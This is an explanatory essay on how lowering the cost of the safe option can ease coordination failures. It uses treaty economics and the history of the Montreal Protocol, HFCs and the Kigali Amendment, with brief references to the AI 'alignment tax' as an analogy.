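# Making the safe option cheap as a way around coordination failure

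## Why groups fail to choose the safe option, and how its price matters

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone than one they could reach by acting together, but that persists because no party gains by changing course alone. Overfishing and climate change are examples. The usual remedy is an agreement that binds everyone, such as a law, quota or treaty. But nobody has the power to bind all sovereign states, and agreements between them are often weak, so the price of the safe option matters. If a harmless chemical or a clean power station costs little more than the harmful kind, each party may choose it for its own reasons. This idea has had some kind of test with refrigerants, solar panels, car exhausts and vaccines. It now comes up in artificial intelligence too, where competing developers may find that a system that reliably does what its makers and users intend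 costs more to build than one that does not. Researchers call this extra cost the alignment tax.

Most of the theory comes from the economics of environmental treaties, much of it from Scott Barrett of Columbia University. It starts from the idea of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and which one person's use does not reduce. A stable climate is a public good, since no country can keep its neighbours from enjoying it. This tempts countries to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit of others' precautions without paying for their own. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) describes a 1988 conference in Toronto whose participants concluded that the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to do so at home. None of them did, and global emissions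 rose by 32 per cent through 2004. Each of the four would have borne the whole cost of its own cuts and received only a small share of the benefit.

### Ten countries and one precaution

Suppose ten countries share a risk. Each can pay 6 for a precaution that is worth 1 to every country, including those that don't pay. The 6 is the cost gap, which is how much more the safe option costs the party choosing it than the dangerous one would. If all ten pay, each receives 10 and spends 6, a net gain of 4.

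But a country that pays spends 6 and adds only 1 to its own benefit, so it ends up 5 worse off than if it had kept its money, however many of the others pay. If the other nine pay, for example, it gets 4 by paying and 9 by not paying. Every country reasons the same way, so nobody pays and all ten get 0. This situation is a prisoners' dilemma, and the outcome in which nobody pays is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

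Whether a precaution runs into this trouble depends on its cost. It returns 1 to the country that pays for it and 10 to all the countries together. If it costs less than 1, each country will buy it without a treaty. If it costs between 1 and 10, the countries would all be better off if everyone paid, but each does better by not paying, so they need an agreement. If it costs more than 10, it is not worth buying, even for the group as a whole. Barrett (2010), in *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, draws the same two boundaries for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

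If the cost falls from 6 to 3, it is still in the middle range, so a country left to itself still does not pay. But a smaller penalty would make it pay. At a cost of 6, staying out saves a country 5, so only a penalty of more than 5 keeps it in. At a cost of 3, staying out saves 2, so a penalty of more than 2 is enough. In *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources*, a report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, Barrett (1995) works through a two-country case in which a penalty of 2 makes cooperation the better choice for each country, whatever the other does.

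The difference between 5 and 2 would hardly matter if a court could impose either one. States have no such court, so the other members must punish violators themselves, and Barrett (1999) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that punishing usually hurts them too. Harsher penalties do more harm to those who impose them, which makes the threat less believable. Punishment is easier in trade disputes because retaliation falls on the offender. When the United States kept its steel tariffs in 2003 after losing at the World Trade Organization, the European Union prepared tariffs on goods including Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. But a country that responds to a neighbour's pollution by polluting more harms every other country, itself included.

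### Agreements that enforce themselves

A treaty between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it even though no higher authority can compel it to. Barrett (1994) modeled such treaties in two ways in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In one model, countries decide whether to sign, and the signatories then choose their effort jointly. In the other, the same countries interact repeatedly. In both models, treaties do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation when many countries share the resource.

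The 1995 report works through an example of the signing model, again with ten countries, but here each country chooses how much to cut its pollution. Together they earn 38,000 with no treaty and would earn 200,000 with full cooperation. The stable treaty has three members and raises the total to 57,200. It is enforced only by signatories cutting more when a country joins and less when one leaves. This is enough to keep three countries in, but a fourth would earn 5,600 inside the treaty and 6,200 outside, so it stays out. Other assumptions about costs and benefits allow treaties of any size up to full membership, but the FAO report adds that when many countries are involved, most sign only if the gap between cooperating and not cooperating is very small.

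The precaution costing 6 shows why. Under the condition in Barrett's 2010 paper, a group of signatories acts if its members' joint benefit covers the cost to each, which here takes six countries. Membership also stops at six. If one of the six leaves, the remaining five no longer find the precaution worthwhile, and the leaver gains nothing. A seventh country would get 6 by staying out, without paying for the precaution, and only 1 by joining. The table repeats the calculation for other costs.

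| Cost of the precaution | Penalty that would hold all ten | Members of the self-enforcing group | Total gain with that group | Total gain if all ten act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | more than 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | more than 5 | 6 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | more than 2 | 3 | 21 | 70 |
| 0.5 | none needed | all ten, with no treaty | 95 | 95 |

Nine of the ten countries sign when the precaution costs 9, but the largest possible total gain is then 10. Halving the cost from 6 to 3 also halves the group, because three countries now find it worthwhile to act without the others, and the rest can benefit without acting. The total gain falls from 24 to 21. (If countries that merely break even prefer not to act, each group needs one more member, and both totals are 28.) Barrett's simulations with a hundred countries show the same pattern. Cutting the cost of air capture from 79.5 to 19.5 shrinks the treaty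 from 80 members to 20, and the total gain falls slightly, from 16,400 to 16,100. A cheaper precaution therefore makes a penalty easier to impose, but without a penalty it may add very little to the total gain until the cost drops below 1.

Economists have objected to these stark models, partly because countries deal with each other repeatedly. Under standard results on repeated games, countries that are patient enough can sustain any outcome, including full cooperation, by threatening to end cooperation if anyone cheats. Barrett replies that this threat assumes countries cannot renegotiate, but they renegotiate all the time. With renegotiation, full cooperation may be impossible among three or more countries. He concedes in the 2010 paper that a slightly looser view of which threats are credible lets every country join, though each then has to promise less.

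In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) restates the limit of three for the standard model, then adds investment in clean technology, which can either help or hinder cooperation. A country that has already built its wind farms has less reason to break a promise to burn less coal, so cheap clean energy makes promises more believable. But that country can also meet a tight emission cap at low cost, so its negotiating partners will give it one. Countries that foresee this invest less before the talks begin, and a series of short-term treaties can leave everyone worse off than no treaty.

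### When each will act if the others do

Since limits on emissions are hard to enforce, a treaty might instead commit its members to develop and adopt a new technology. Barrett examined that idea in a 2006 paper, *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*. In a reply, *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009) report that he found such a treaty generally would not solve the problem. If the new technology costs a country more than its own share of the benefit, the country still has an incentive to free ride by not adopting it. The exception is a technology with increasing returns, one that is worth more to each country the more others adopt it.

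To see the effect of the exception, suppose that in the ten-country example each country that takes the precaution gains a further 1 for every other country that has taken it, because spare parts and trained engineers become easier to find. The cost is still 6, so a country acting alone still loses 5. It breaks even by joining five others and gains by joining six or more. If all ten act, each nets 13, and a country that stayed out would get only 9, so none wants to leave. There are now two stable outcomes, one in which no country acts and one in which all ten do.

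This is the assurance case, in which each party will act if it is sure that the others will. It is easy to confuse with free riding, because in both cases everyone may do nothing while a better outcome is available. The two differ in what a country would do if it knew that all the others would pay. It would keep its money under free riding, as in the original example, but would pay in the assurance case, where the group lacks only a believable promise.

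Cost matters here too, though its effect is more gradual than before. If the precaution costs 6, a country gains by adopting it only once six others have, but if it costs 3, three others are enough. Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, call a group whose adoption can bring in the rest a tipping set, and cheaper technology makes that set smaller. In a later lecture, *Getting to Zero*, Barrett (2022) argues that this is a reason to fund research beyond the money it saves, because research can lower the tipping point or turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, the broader class that includes the assurance case. Research can also do neither, if the cost stays too high for adoption to benefit a country however many others adopt.

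Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested whether groups of five people playing for money would choose a tipping game over a prisoners' dilemma. Each group voted four times on which game to play, and played five rounds of its choice after each vote. Every group that chose the tipping game reached full contributions. When that game could pay as much as perfect cooperation in the dilemma, all the groups soon moved to it. When its best payoff was 8, against 10 in the dilemma, only half did. The others stayed with the dilemma because they had cooperated rather well in it, and they earned less as a result. Five people who can see one another's votes are very different from a treaty conference, but preferring a higher payoff to one the group can sustain is a familiar mistake.

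Assurance is also fragile. A known threshold for catastrophe can create it without any special technology. If catastrophe follows once total emissions pass a certain level, a large emitter that expects enough others to limit their emissions has good reason to do the same. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* cites further work by Barrett and Dannenberg in which uncertainty about where the threshold is turns the situation back into a prisoners' dilemma.

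### Who pays to bring the cost down

Barrett's 2006 paper treated the cost of adoption as fixed, but Hoel and de Zeeuw let it fall as countries spend more on research. In their example, twenty countries each gain 1 from every adopter, and adoption costs 225 divided by total research spending. If the twenty spend 225 between them, the cost falls to 1, every country adopts on its own, and each nets 7.75. Under a treaty, sixteen members can spend less on research, accept a higher cost of adoption, and still net 8.5 each, while the four outsiders benefit without contributing. The sixteen stay together because if one left, the other fifteen would do better to dissolve the treaty, and every country would net only 7.75.

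That is a far larger treaty than the usual models allow, but it depends on the fallback, in which the twenty countries have to fund the research without a treaty. Each will do so only if it expects the others to, and if nobody expects it, nobody spending anything is also an equilibrium. Funding the research is therefore an assurance problem itself. It may be worse than that, because knowledge leaks across borders. In *Non-cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology*, Jaakkola and van der Ploeg find "double free-riding", in which each country leaves it to the others both to cut emissions and to do the research that would make cutting them cheap.

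Public research can lower the cost of the safe option. So can induced innovation, in which a rule, a price or an expected market prompts invention by making the old technology less attractive. *The Coming Global Climate–Technology Revolution* (Barrett 2009) gives this as one reason to put a price on carbon, since firms otherwise have too little reason to invent. Yet a carbon price is itself costly, and each country would rather the others adopted one, so someone has to act before the cost of the safe option has fallen. History is a better guide than theory to how far that cost then falls, and for whom. When does a lower cost replace an agreement, when does it make one possible, and when does it do neither?

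## The Montreal Protocol: substitutes before or after the treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, is the usual example of an environmental treaty that worked. The most important of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foam, spray cans and the cleaning of circuit boards. Within a decade, world production of CFCs had fallen by over 80 per cent. A common explanation is that good substitutes already existed, so giving up CFCs cost little. The *New York Times* wrote in 2002 that substitutes had been "readily available", and *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) held that American manufacturers had begun to switch before the negotiations ended. If so, the treaty required little more than its members would have done without it, as Barrett's 1994 theory predicts for a treaty with many members.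 But if the substitutes came later, and because of the treaty, then a group can sign first and bring the cost down afterwards.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs are stable near the ground but drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, transfers it to a free oxygen atom and emerges unchanged, so it can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes more skin cancer. An executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative".

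Before the science was settled, American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from all but essential aerosols. American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent at little cost, because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries also introduced bans. This was the easy case in the ten-country example, where a precaution is so cheap that a country takes it without a treaty. The European Community refused to follow, and its producers kept selling CFCs. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) estimate that the American ban lost DuPont and its domestic rivals about 20 per cent of the world market.

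Refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents were harder, since most of them needed a new chemical that behaved much like a CFC. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont spent some $70 million looking for one in the second half of the 1970s. Around 1981 the manufacturers gave up, because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. By then there was little sign of new regulation. The incoming Reagan administration disliked regulation, and in 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, recalled that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

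In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. The following year two DuPont scientists modelled growth in CFC use and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September 1986 the company came out in favour of international limits, and that year it also revived its research on substitutes. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC use at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of those levels from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. It only froze the use of halons, related chemicals for putting out fires. The treaty would take effect once eleven countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

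### What the patents show

Whether substitutes were ready depends partly on what "ready" means. A CFC contains only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less harm to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, which does no harm to it, although HFCs later proved to be powerful greenhouse gases. Chemists had known of such molecules for decades, and firms already made HCFC-22 in bulk. But for most uses, nobody knew how to produce the promising molecules cheaply, how toxic they were, or how much manufacturers would have to redesign their equipment.

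*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) was the first quantitative test of when the work on substitutes took place. Dugoua listed 14 candidate substitutes, 12 from a scientific report of December 1988 and two from histories of the episode. She then searched for every name of each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 other names) in American patents granted from 1976 to 2000 and in about 1.8 million scientific articles. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Very few dated from before 1987, and their number was not growing in those earlier years.

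Research on the substitutes might have risen after 1987 only because chemical research was growing in general. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, which are widely used industrial chemicals, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that have nothing to do with ozone. Her first method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the substitutes. She chose the 28 pollutants whose patent counts had moved most like the substitutes' counts before 1987, and she adjusted for the subject matter of the documents. From 1988 to 1992 each substitute gained about 21 more patents a year than it would have if it had followed the comparison group, an increase of nearly 400 per cent on the earlier average of 5.4. Articles rose by over 500 per cent. The effect became statistically clear in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles,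 which is about the delay one would expect from laboratory work.

That first figure is probably too high, because about 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one molecule, and counting molecule by molecule turns 3,270 patents into 5,999 observations. Dugoua's second method, synthetic control, treats all 14 substitutes as one and compares them with a mix of pollutants, weighted to track the substitutes up to 1985. Between 1988 and 1992, the substitutes had 84 more patents a year than the mix, an increase of about 135 per cent. For articles, the increase was about 177 per cent. When Dugoua repeated the exercise on each pollutant in turn, as if the treaty had covered it, most showed a much smaller gap. The lower estimate also fits other evidence. An earlier study had forecast that a cap would raise CFC prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent, which would make the response of patents to prices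 broadly similar to that found for energy-saving technology and fuel prices.

European officials suspected at the time that American producers had developed substitutes in secret. If they had, they would have had a strong reason to file patents as soon as the treaty was signed, because several firms were working on the same molecules and the first to file would own the invention. But monthly patent applications did not jump after September 1987. They rose gradually over the next two years, and followed much the same path for firms that had patented on the substitutes before as for firms that had not. Of the 566 firms that obtained such patents after the treaty, 87 per cent were newcomers. DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, did file a few patents in the weeks after the signing that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some technologies. Most of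 their patents, though, date from after 1989.

This is good evidence against a large hidden stock of inventions, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone set off the research. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, linked CFCs to the Antarctic hole and reported losses over the northern hemisphere as well. Congress passed domestic controls in 1990, and governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992. None of these events affected the demand for research on benzene, so the comparison group cannot separate their effects from that of the original treaty. Dugoua intends her estimate to include the later amendments and the national laws that implemented them. On that reading, the 135 per cent is the effect of the whole ozone regime, starting with the 1987 text.

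The scientific news is a bigger problem, because it would have arrived without any treaty. Dugoua looks at six substitutes that had only industrial uses, which consumers would not have noticed. Patents on nearly all of them also rose sharply, so public pressure is an unlikely explanation. But firms might also have expected the news to lead to strict national laws. In 1986 the head of the American CFC industry's lobby and a DuPont manager already thought such laws were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

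The evidence also has smaller weaknesses. The pollutants were chosen by their trend before 1987, which guarantees some of the resemblance that makes the comparison look fair. About a quarter of the organisations with patents on substitutes had also patented on the pollutants, and if they moved chemists from the pollutants to the substitutes, the gap would overstate the gain. Patents also do not measure cost, which governments weigh when deciding whether to accept a tougher target. The best sign that costs and obstacles fell is how quickly products appeared. In 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, the leading replacement in refrigeration, before 1993. A year later DuPont announced that it would start by the end of 1990.

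### Early inventions and DuPont's interest

The political scientist Roger Pielke (2012), in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion*, draws the opposite conclusion, that "innovation preceded a treaty". In a longer essay, *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, he notes that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976, patented a process for making it in 1980, and applied for over 20 patents on alternatives just before and after the signing. These facts are compatible with Dugoua's counts, in which patents that mention HFC-134a averaged one a year before 1987 and about 30 a year from 1987 to 1990. DuPont stopped work on HFC-134a soon after 1980 because no customer would pay for it, so before the treaty substitutes were only a credible prospect. Pielke himself quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called the issue a "chicken-and-egg situation" in which neither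 regulation nor substitutes could come without the other.

The prospect was worth most to DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the main CFCs as a poor business by the mid-1980s. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many plants, and inflation-adjusted prices had not risen for more than ten years. Only a few large companies could make the substitutes, which they expected to sell at five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, with better margins. Customers would complain but pay, because the refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. The substitutes' high cost had ended the research in 1981, but it was now an attraction, provided that a law took the cheap product off the market.

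The law also had to apply abroad. DuPont had watched European companies take its share of the market after the aerosol ban, and according to Maxwell and Briscoe its support for the treaty depended on assurances that they would gain no advantage this time. *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (Grundmann, 2012) also lists the wish for equal terms with Europe among the causes of the agreement. DuPont also had reason to prefer a gradual treaty to a strict American law, since EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating.

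DuPont opposed regulation through ten years of scientific uncertainty and changed its position when regulation began to look profitable, or at least unavoidable. Its managers always said that they had followed the science, and within days of the Ozone Trends Panel's report the company did promise to stop making CFCs altogether. It could afford to, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Its hopes of profit were only partly met, because Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, and the electronics industry, DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC market, found ways to do without either CFCs or the substitutes.

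The commercial reading strengthens the case that the treaty mattered. No company or government acting alone could have created a market for a refrigerant at five times the old price. MIT Technology Review's *Remembering the Montreal Protocol* (2007) reports that DuPont, by its own account, spent $500 million on substitutes in the few years after the treaty set a timetable.

### A precaution worth taking alone

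A precaution's cost matters only relative to its benefit, and for the United States the benefit was very large. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memorandum of 15 May 1987, Thomas Moore gave the view of the President's Council of Economic Advisers that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. Moore valued this at $1,328 billion, against costs of at most $13 billion, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1. A further 30 per cent cut would bring another $106 billion in benefits at a much lower ratio of benefit to cost, but Moore still thought it worth making.

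The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated that the United States would gain $3,575 billion by 2075 under the treaty and $1,373 billion if it acted alone, at a cost of $21 billion either way. Sunstein concludes that the country never faced a prisoners' dilemma, because cutting CFCs was worth the cost whatever other countries did. On this view, the United States needed the treaty to bring in other countries.

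The figures depend heavily on the value of lives saved several generations ahead, and Moore's assume that people would not protect themselves from stronger sunlight. But even a tenfold error would leave the benefits far above the costs. A more serious difficulty is that the United States did not act alone on anything expensive. From 1978 to 1987 it regulated only aerosols, which had cheap replacements, and industry blocked the EPA's 1980 proposal to go further. In those years the danger looked smaller and the substitutes more expensive than they did in 1987.

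Grundmann goes further and denies that the cost-benefit study was decisive. He describes a coalition of officials and scientists from the EPA, NASA, the State Department and elsewhere that prevailed over a reluctant White House. Sunstein bases much of his account on the same book, by the chief American negotiator Richard Benedick, and quotes a participant who called the study a "major break" in the internal dispute. Reagan eventually overruled the sceptics in his administration. He had twice had skin cancers removed, and some have suggested that this influenced him more than any cost-benefit figures.

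Whichever of them is right about Reagan's motives, the cost estimates were forecasts. Moore noted that the bill "could be much less if substitutes for CFCs are cheaper than presently anticipated". Dugoua makes the same general distinction between forecast and actual costs. The 1987 signatories accepted a target they expected to be cheap to meet, but chemists and engineers still had to develop the cheap substitutes.

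### Trade restrictions, money and the ratchet

Trade provisions made the commitment credible. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty, and threatened to extend the ban to goods made using CFCs. Like the threatened tariffs in the steel dispute, these restrictions mainly hurt their target. They also protect members' own companies from competitors who might otherwise move production to a country without controls. The restrictions become more effective as membership grows, because countries outside the treaty lose access to more of the world's markets. This pushes the problem towards the assurance case. However, the restrictions work only against production that members can detect, as became clear when scientists traced emissions to illegal CFC-11 plants.

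Poorer countries had a different objection. The industrial countries had used more than 80 per cent of all CFCs, yet developing countries would also have to give up a cheap refrigerant. Their use was growing fast, and if they had refused to ratify, that growth could have undone the cuts elsewhere. At the London meeting of 1990, the richer members set up a multilateral fund to help poorer countries pay for the change and promised them easier access to the technology. But the richer members rejected compulsory licensing, so the substitutes stayed in the hands of a few large companies. Small producers in developing countries could not compete in the new markets and were among the losers.

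The members tightened the targets quickly. In London they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out of the main CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Dugoua regards these revisions as the real success, because in 1987 neither producers nor users of CFCs thought a full phase-out was feasible. She explains them by adding induced innovation to the standard model of treaties, in which the cost of cutting pollution stays the same over time. In her model, the more countries cut in one period, the cheaper further cuts become in the next, because firms have had to experiment with new chemicals and equipment to comply.

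In the ten-country example, suppose that two successive cuts are each worth 1 to every country, and that the first costs each country 0.9 and the second 6. All ten accept the first cut, and none would make the second by itself. If work on the first cut lowers the cost of the second to 0.9, all ten accept that as well. If it lowers the cost only to 3, they still need a penalty of more than 2, which trade restrictions might supply. Small binding steps can thus lead to a target that was out of reach at the start, but only with a large fall in cost or a penalty in the treaty, and the Montreal Protocol had both.

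Even if countries would have taken the first step anyway, the treaty added scale, since a substitute has a far bigger market under a rule that binds nearly all the large producers than under a rule in one country. The range of uses a rule covers also seems to matter. The American aerosol ban restricted the largest use of CFCs, yet patents on the 14 substitutes barely moved after it, because switching to products such as roll-on deodorants did not help anyone build a better refrigerator. A first step seems to lower later costs only if it reaches some uses that have no cheap alternative, as the 50 per cent target did.

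Companies also made the later steps easier by testing the new chemicals together. In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen CFC producers set up joint programmes to study the chemicals' toxicity and environmental effects. Every firm needed the results, and none could gain much by keeping them private. The firms still competed fiercely over how to manufacture the chemicals.

Falkner doubts that the treaty drove this process as much as economists suppose. The same rules applied to every industry that used CFCs, yet the industries behaved very differently. Electronics firms, which had called their solvent CFC-113 irreplaceable, found that they could clean circuit boards with other liquids or skip the cleaning. World consumption of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigeration and air-conditioning companies relied on their chemical suppliers to find substitutes, and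 their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose until 1990. American car makers switched so late that the government asked DuPont to keep producing CFCs for an extra year for servicing old car air conditioners.

Falkner argues that companies had a large say in what governments thought possible because they decided which technologies reached the market. DuPont endorsed a complete phase-out two years before the London meeting did. In April 1989 the German producer Hoechst set itself a deadline of 1995, and Germany then argued for the same date in the European Community. But a substitute that makes one agreement possible can also give companies that have just invested in it a reason to resist the next. HCFCs harm ozone, though less than CFCs do, and their makers successfully lobbied to keep them in use for a long time. At Copenhagen the American delegation secured their use in the air conditioners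 of large buildings until 2030.

This history fits Dugoua's model reasonably well. The signing raised the expected value of substitutes, firms invested in them, and the firms' progress changed what negotiators would accept in the next round. But the history limits the claim that governments set the pace, because the phase-out went fastest where someone in the industry had found a cheaper method or expected to profit from the change.

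### Methyl bromide, where the cheap substitute was missing

The same treaty made slower progress against methyl bromide, a gas that farmers pumped into the soil to kill pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and peppers. In 1997 the members agreed that developed countries would end its use by 2005, with exemptions for critical uses. Developing countries had until 2015. According to *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, a post by the American environmental group NRDC, everyone expected the exemptions to be tiny.

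The test for an exemption was much looser than it had been for CFCs. An essential use of a CFC had to be necessary to the functioning of society, but a strawberry grower could get an exemption by showing that no alternative was feasible, taking cost into account. In 2007 the trade paper Vegetable Growers News reported in *Phase-Out Continues; Critical Use Exemptions Continue* that many American growers still could not find a good replacement for treating soil. The EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* rule allowed critical uses for 2016, eleven years after the deadline, and the treaty's members were still deciding on exemptions for 2020 and 2021.

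Cost was not the only reason for the delay. NRDC notes that growers in Europe, Australia and many other places cut their use of methyl bromide rapidly and in most cases stopped. The United Nations' *Phasing out Methyl Bromide in developing countries* records that poorer countries had replaced over 85 per cent of controlled uses by 2013, ahead of their deadline. So alternatives existed for many crops and soils. The United States was the large exception, and growers and the chemical's producers fought the ban hardest there. No company was in DuPont's position, with a more profitable product ready and a reason to want the old one gone. The treaty still had its trade restrictions, but they could do little about members that used exemptions it allowed.

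## HFCs: a substitute that created a second problem

Some strawberry growers never found a cheap replacement for methyl bromide. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners soon had two cheap replacements for CFCs, but both did harm. HCFCs still depleted ozone, though less than CFCs did, while HFCs did not deplete ozone but warmed the climate.

### Taking out the chlorine

CFCs reach the stratosphere because they are so stable, and adding hydrogen makes them less stable. In the lower atmosphere, short-lived particles called hydroxyl radicals pull hydrogen atoms off other molecules, so an HCFC, which has some hydrogen and some chlorine, mostly breaks up before it can reach the ozone layer. An HFC has no chlorine. It contains fluorine, but a free fluorine atom quickly combines with hydrogen to form a stable compound, so it destroys almost no ozone.

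All these chemicals still trap heat. Their carbon-fluorine bonds absorb infrared radiation, partly at wavelengths that carbon dioxide and water vapour let escape to space. These bonds are also very strong, which helps make a refrigerant hard to burn and slow to react.

Climate scientists compare gases by global warming potential (GWP), which is the heat that one kilogram of a gas traps over a set period, usually a hundred years, divided by the heat that one kilogram of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in cars and many refrigerators, has a GWP of 1,430. If an air conditioner leaks one kilogram of it, that is equivalent to emitting 1.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as comes from burning 620 litres of petrol. Over twenty years, the GWP of HFC-134a is higher, about 3,800, because the gas lasts about 14 years in the air on average, while much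 of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries.

The table compares four refrigerants. The GWPs of the first three come from the ozone treaty. The fourth is a newer refrigerant for cars, and its GWP comes from *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, a 2013 presentation by McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont.

| Refrigerant | Chlorine atoms | Harm to ozone (CFC-11 = 1) | GWP over 100 years | Carbon dioxide equivalent of a 1 kg leak |
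|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 2 | 1 | 10,900 | 10.9 tonnes |
| HCFC-22 | 1 | 0.055 | 1,810 | 1.81 tonnes |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 0 | 1,430 | 1.43 tonnes |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | 0 | about 4 | about 4 kg |

GWP covers only the gas that escapes. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, most emissions from cooling come from the electricity the machines use. So a refrigerant with a low GWP could still be a poor choice if it made an air conditioner much less efficient.

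### Early warnings

CFCs had succeeded because they did not burn and were not very poisonous, and almost every other refrigerant was more flammable or more toxic. Producers therefore looked for "drop-in" substitutes, close relatives of CFCs that customers could use with little change to their equipment. Falkner reports that scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon be unacceptable, and that people were already concerned about HFCs' effect on global warming. Companies rushed to expand production of HCFC-22 anyway, and raced to make HFC-134a. Industry and officials in North America and Europe wanted replacements on the market quickly, and largely ignored warnings that governments might one day regulate these chemicals too.

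The hurry was understandable, since ozone loss was already under way. But the negotiators never seriously considered government research programmes to find substitutes, so the options were those that chemical companies wanted to develop. Older refrigerants such as ammonia, propane and carbon dioxide offered producers much less profit. Ammonia is also poisonous, propane burns, and carbon dioxide needs high pressure, but all three were still usable in some machines. In 1993 an East German manufacturer working with Greenpeace began to sell home refrigerators cooled with propane and isobutane, and hydrocarbon refrigerators later became standard in European homes.

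Producers disagreed about how long HCFCs should stay in use. DuPont and two European firms expanded HCFC production while developing HFCs. The British company ICI added no new HCFC capacity and urged its customers to go straight to HFCs. Governments came to differ similarly. By the early 1990s most European countries, which had resisted controls on CFCs, were pressing for an early end to HCFCs, while the United States held back.

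The treaty's members added HCFCs to the list of controlled chemicals in 1992. Developing countries have until 1 January 2030 to stop using them, apart from small amounts for servicing old equipment, according to *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), an account of negotiations by the Canadian research institute IISD. The members set no limit on HFCs until 2016. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, counted HFCs among the greenhouse gases, but a country could meet its target by cutting other gases, and developing countries had no targets.

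Specialists in chemical safety call this pattern regrettable substitution. A rule usually targets one harm, and buyers then choose the cheapest product that avoids it. Switching costs include redesigning equipment as well as buying the new product, so the cheapest substitute is often the one most like the banned chemical. This similarity makes it more likely to share harms the rule does not cover. For example, many plastics makers replaced bisphenol A with bisphenol S, a close relative that also interferes with hormones. (AI safety methods that cost less because they achieve less raise a similar worry.) The Montreal Protocol in 1987 defined a safe refrigerant by its effect on ozone, and HFCs fully met that definition.

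### The Kigali Amendment

Phasing out CFCs had also been good for the climate. In a presentation, McFarland puts the benefit at five to six times the Kyoto Protocol's target and warns that growth in HFCs could undo it. According to a tribute in the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment (NOAA, 2022), McFarland was the first to describe how important future HFC emissions would be. In 2008, NRDC was among the first to propose using the ozone treaty against HFCs, according to *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026). By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year as countries gave up the older chemicals and bought more air conditioners.

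On 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiation and an all-night final session, the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut the production and use of HFCs. They divided themselves into four groups. The start dates and final cuts in the table come from the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

| Countries | Baseline years | First limit | Intermediate cuts | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
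| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
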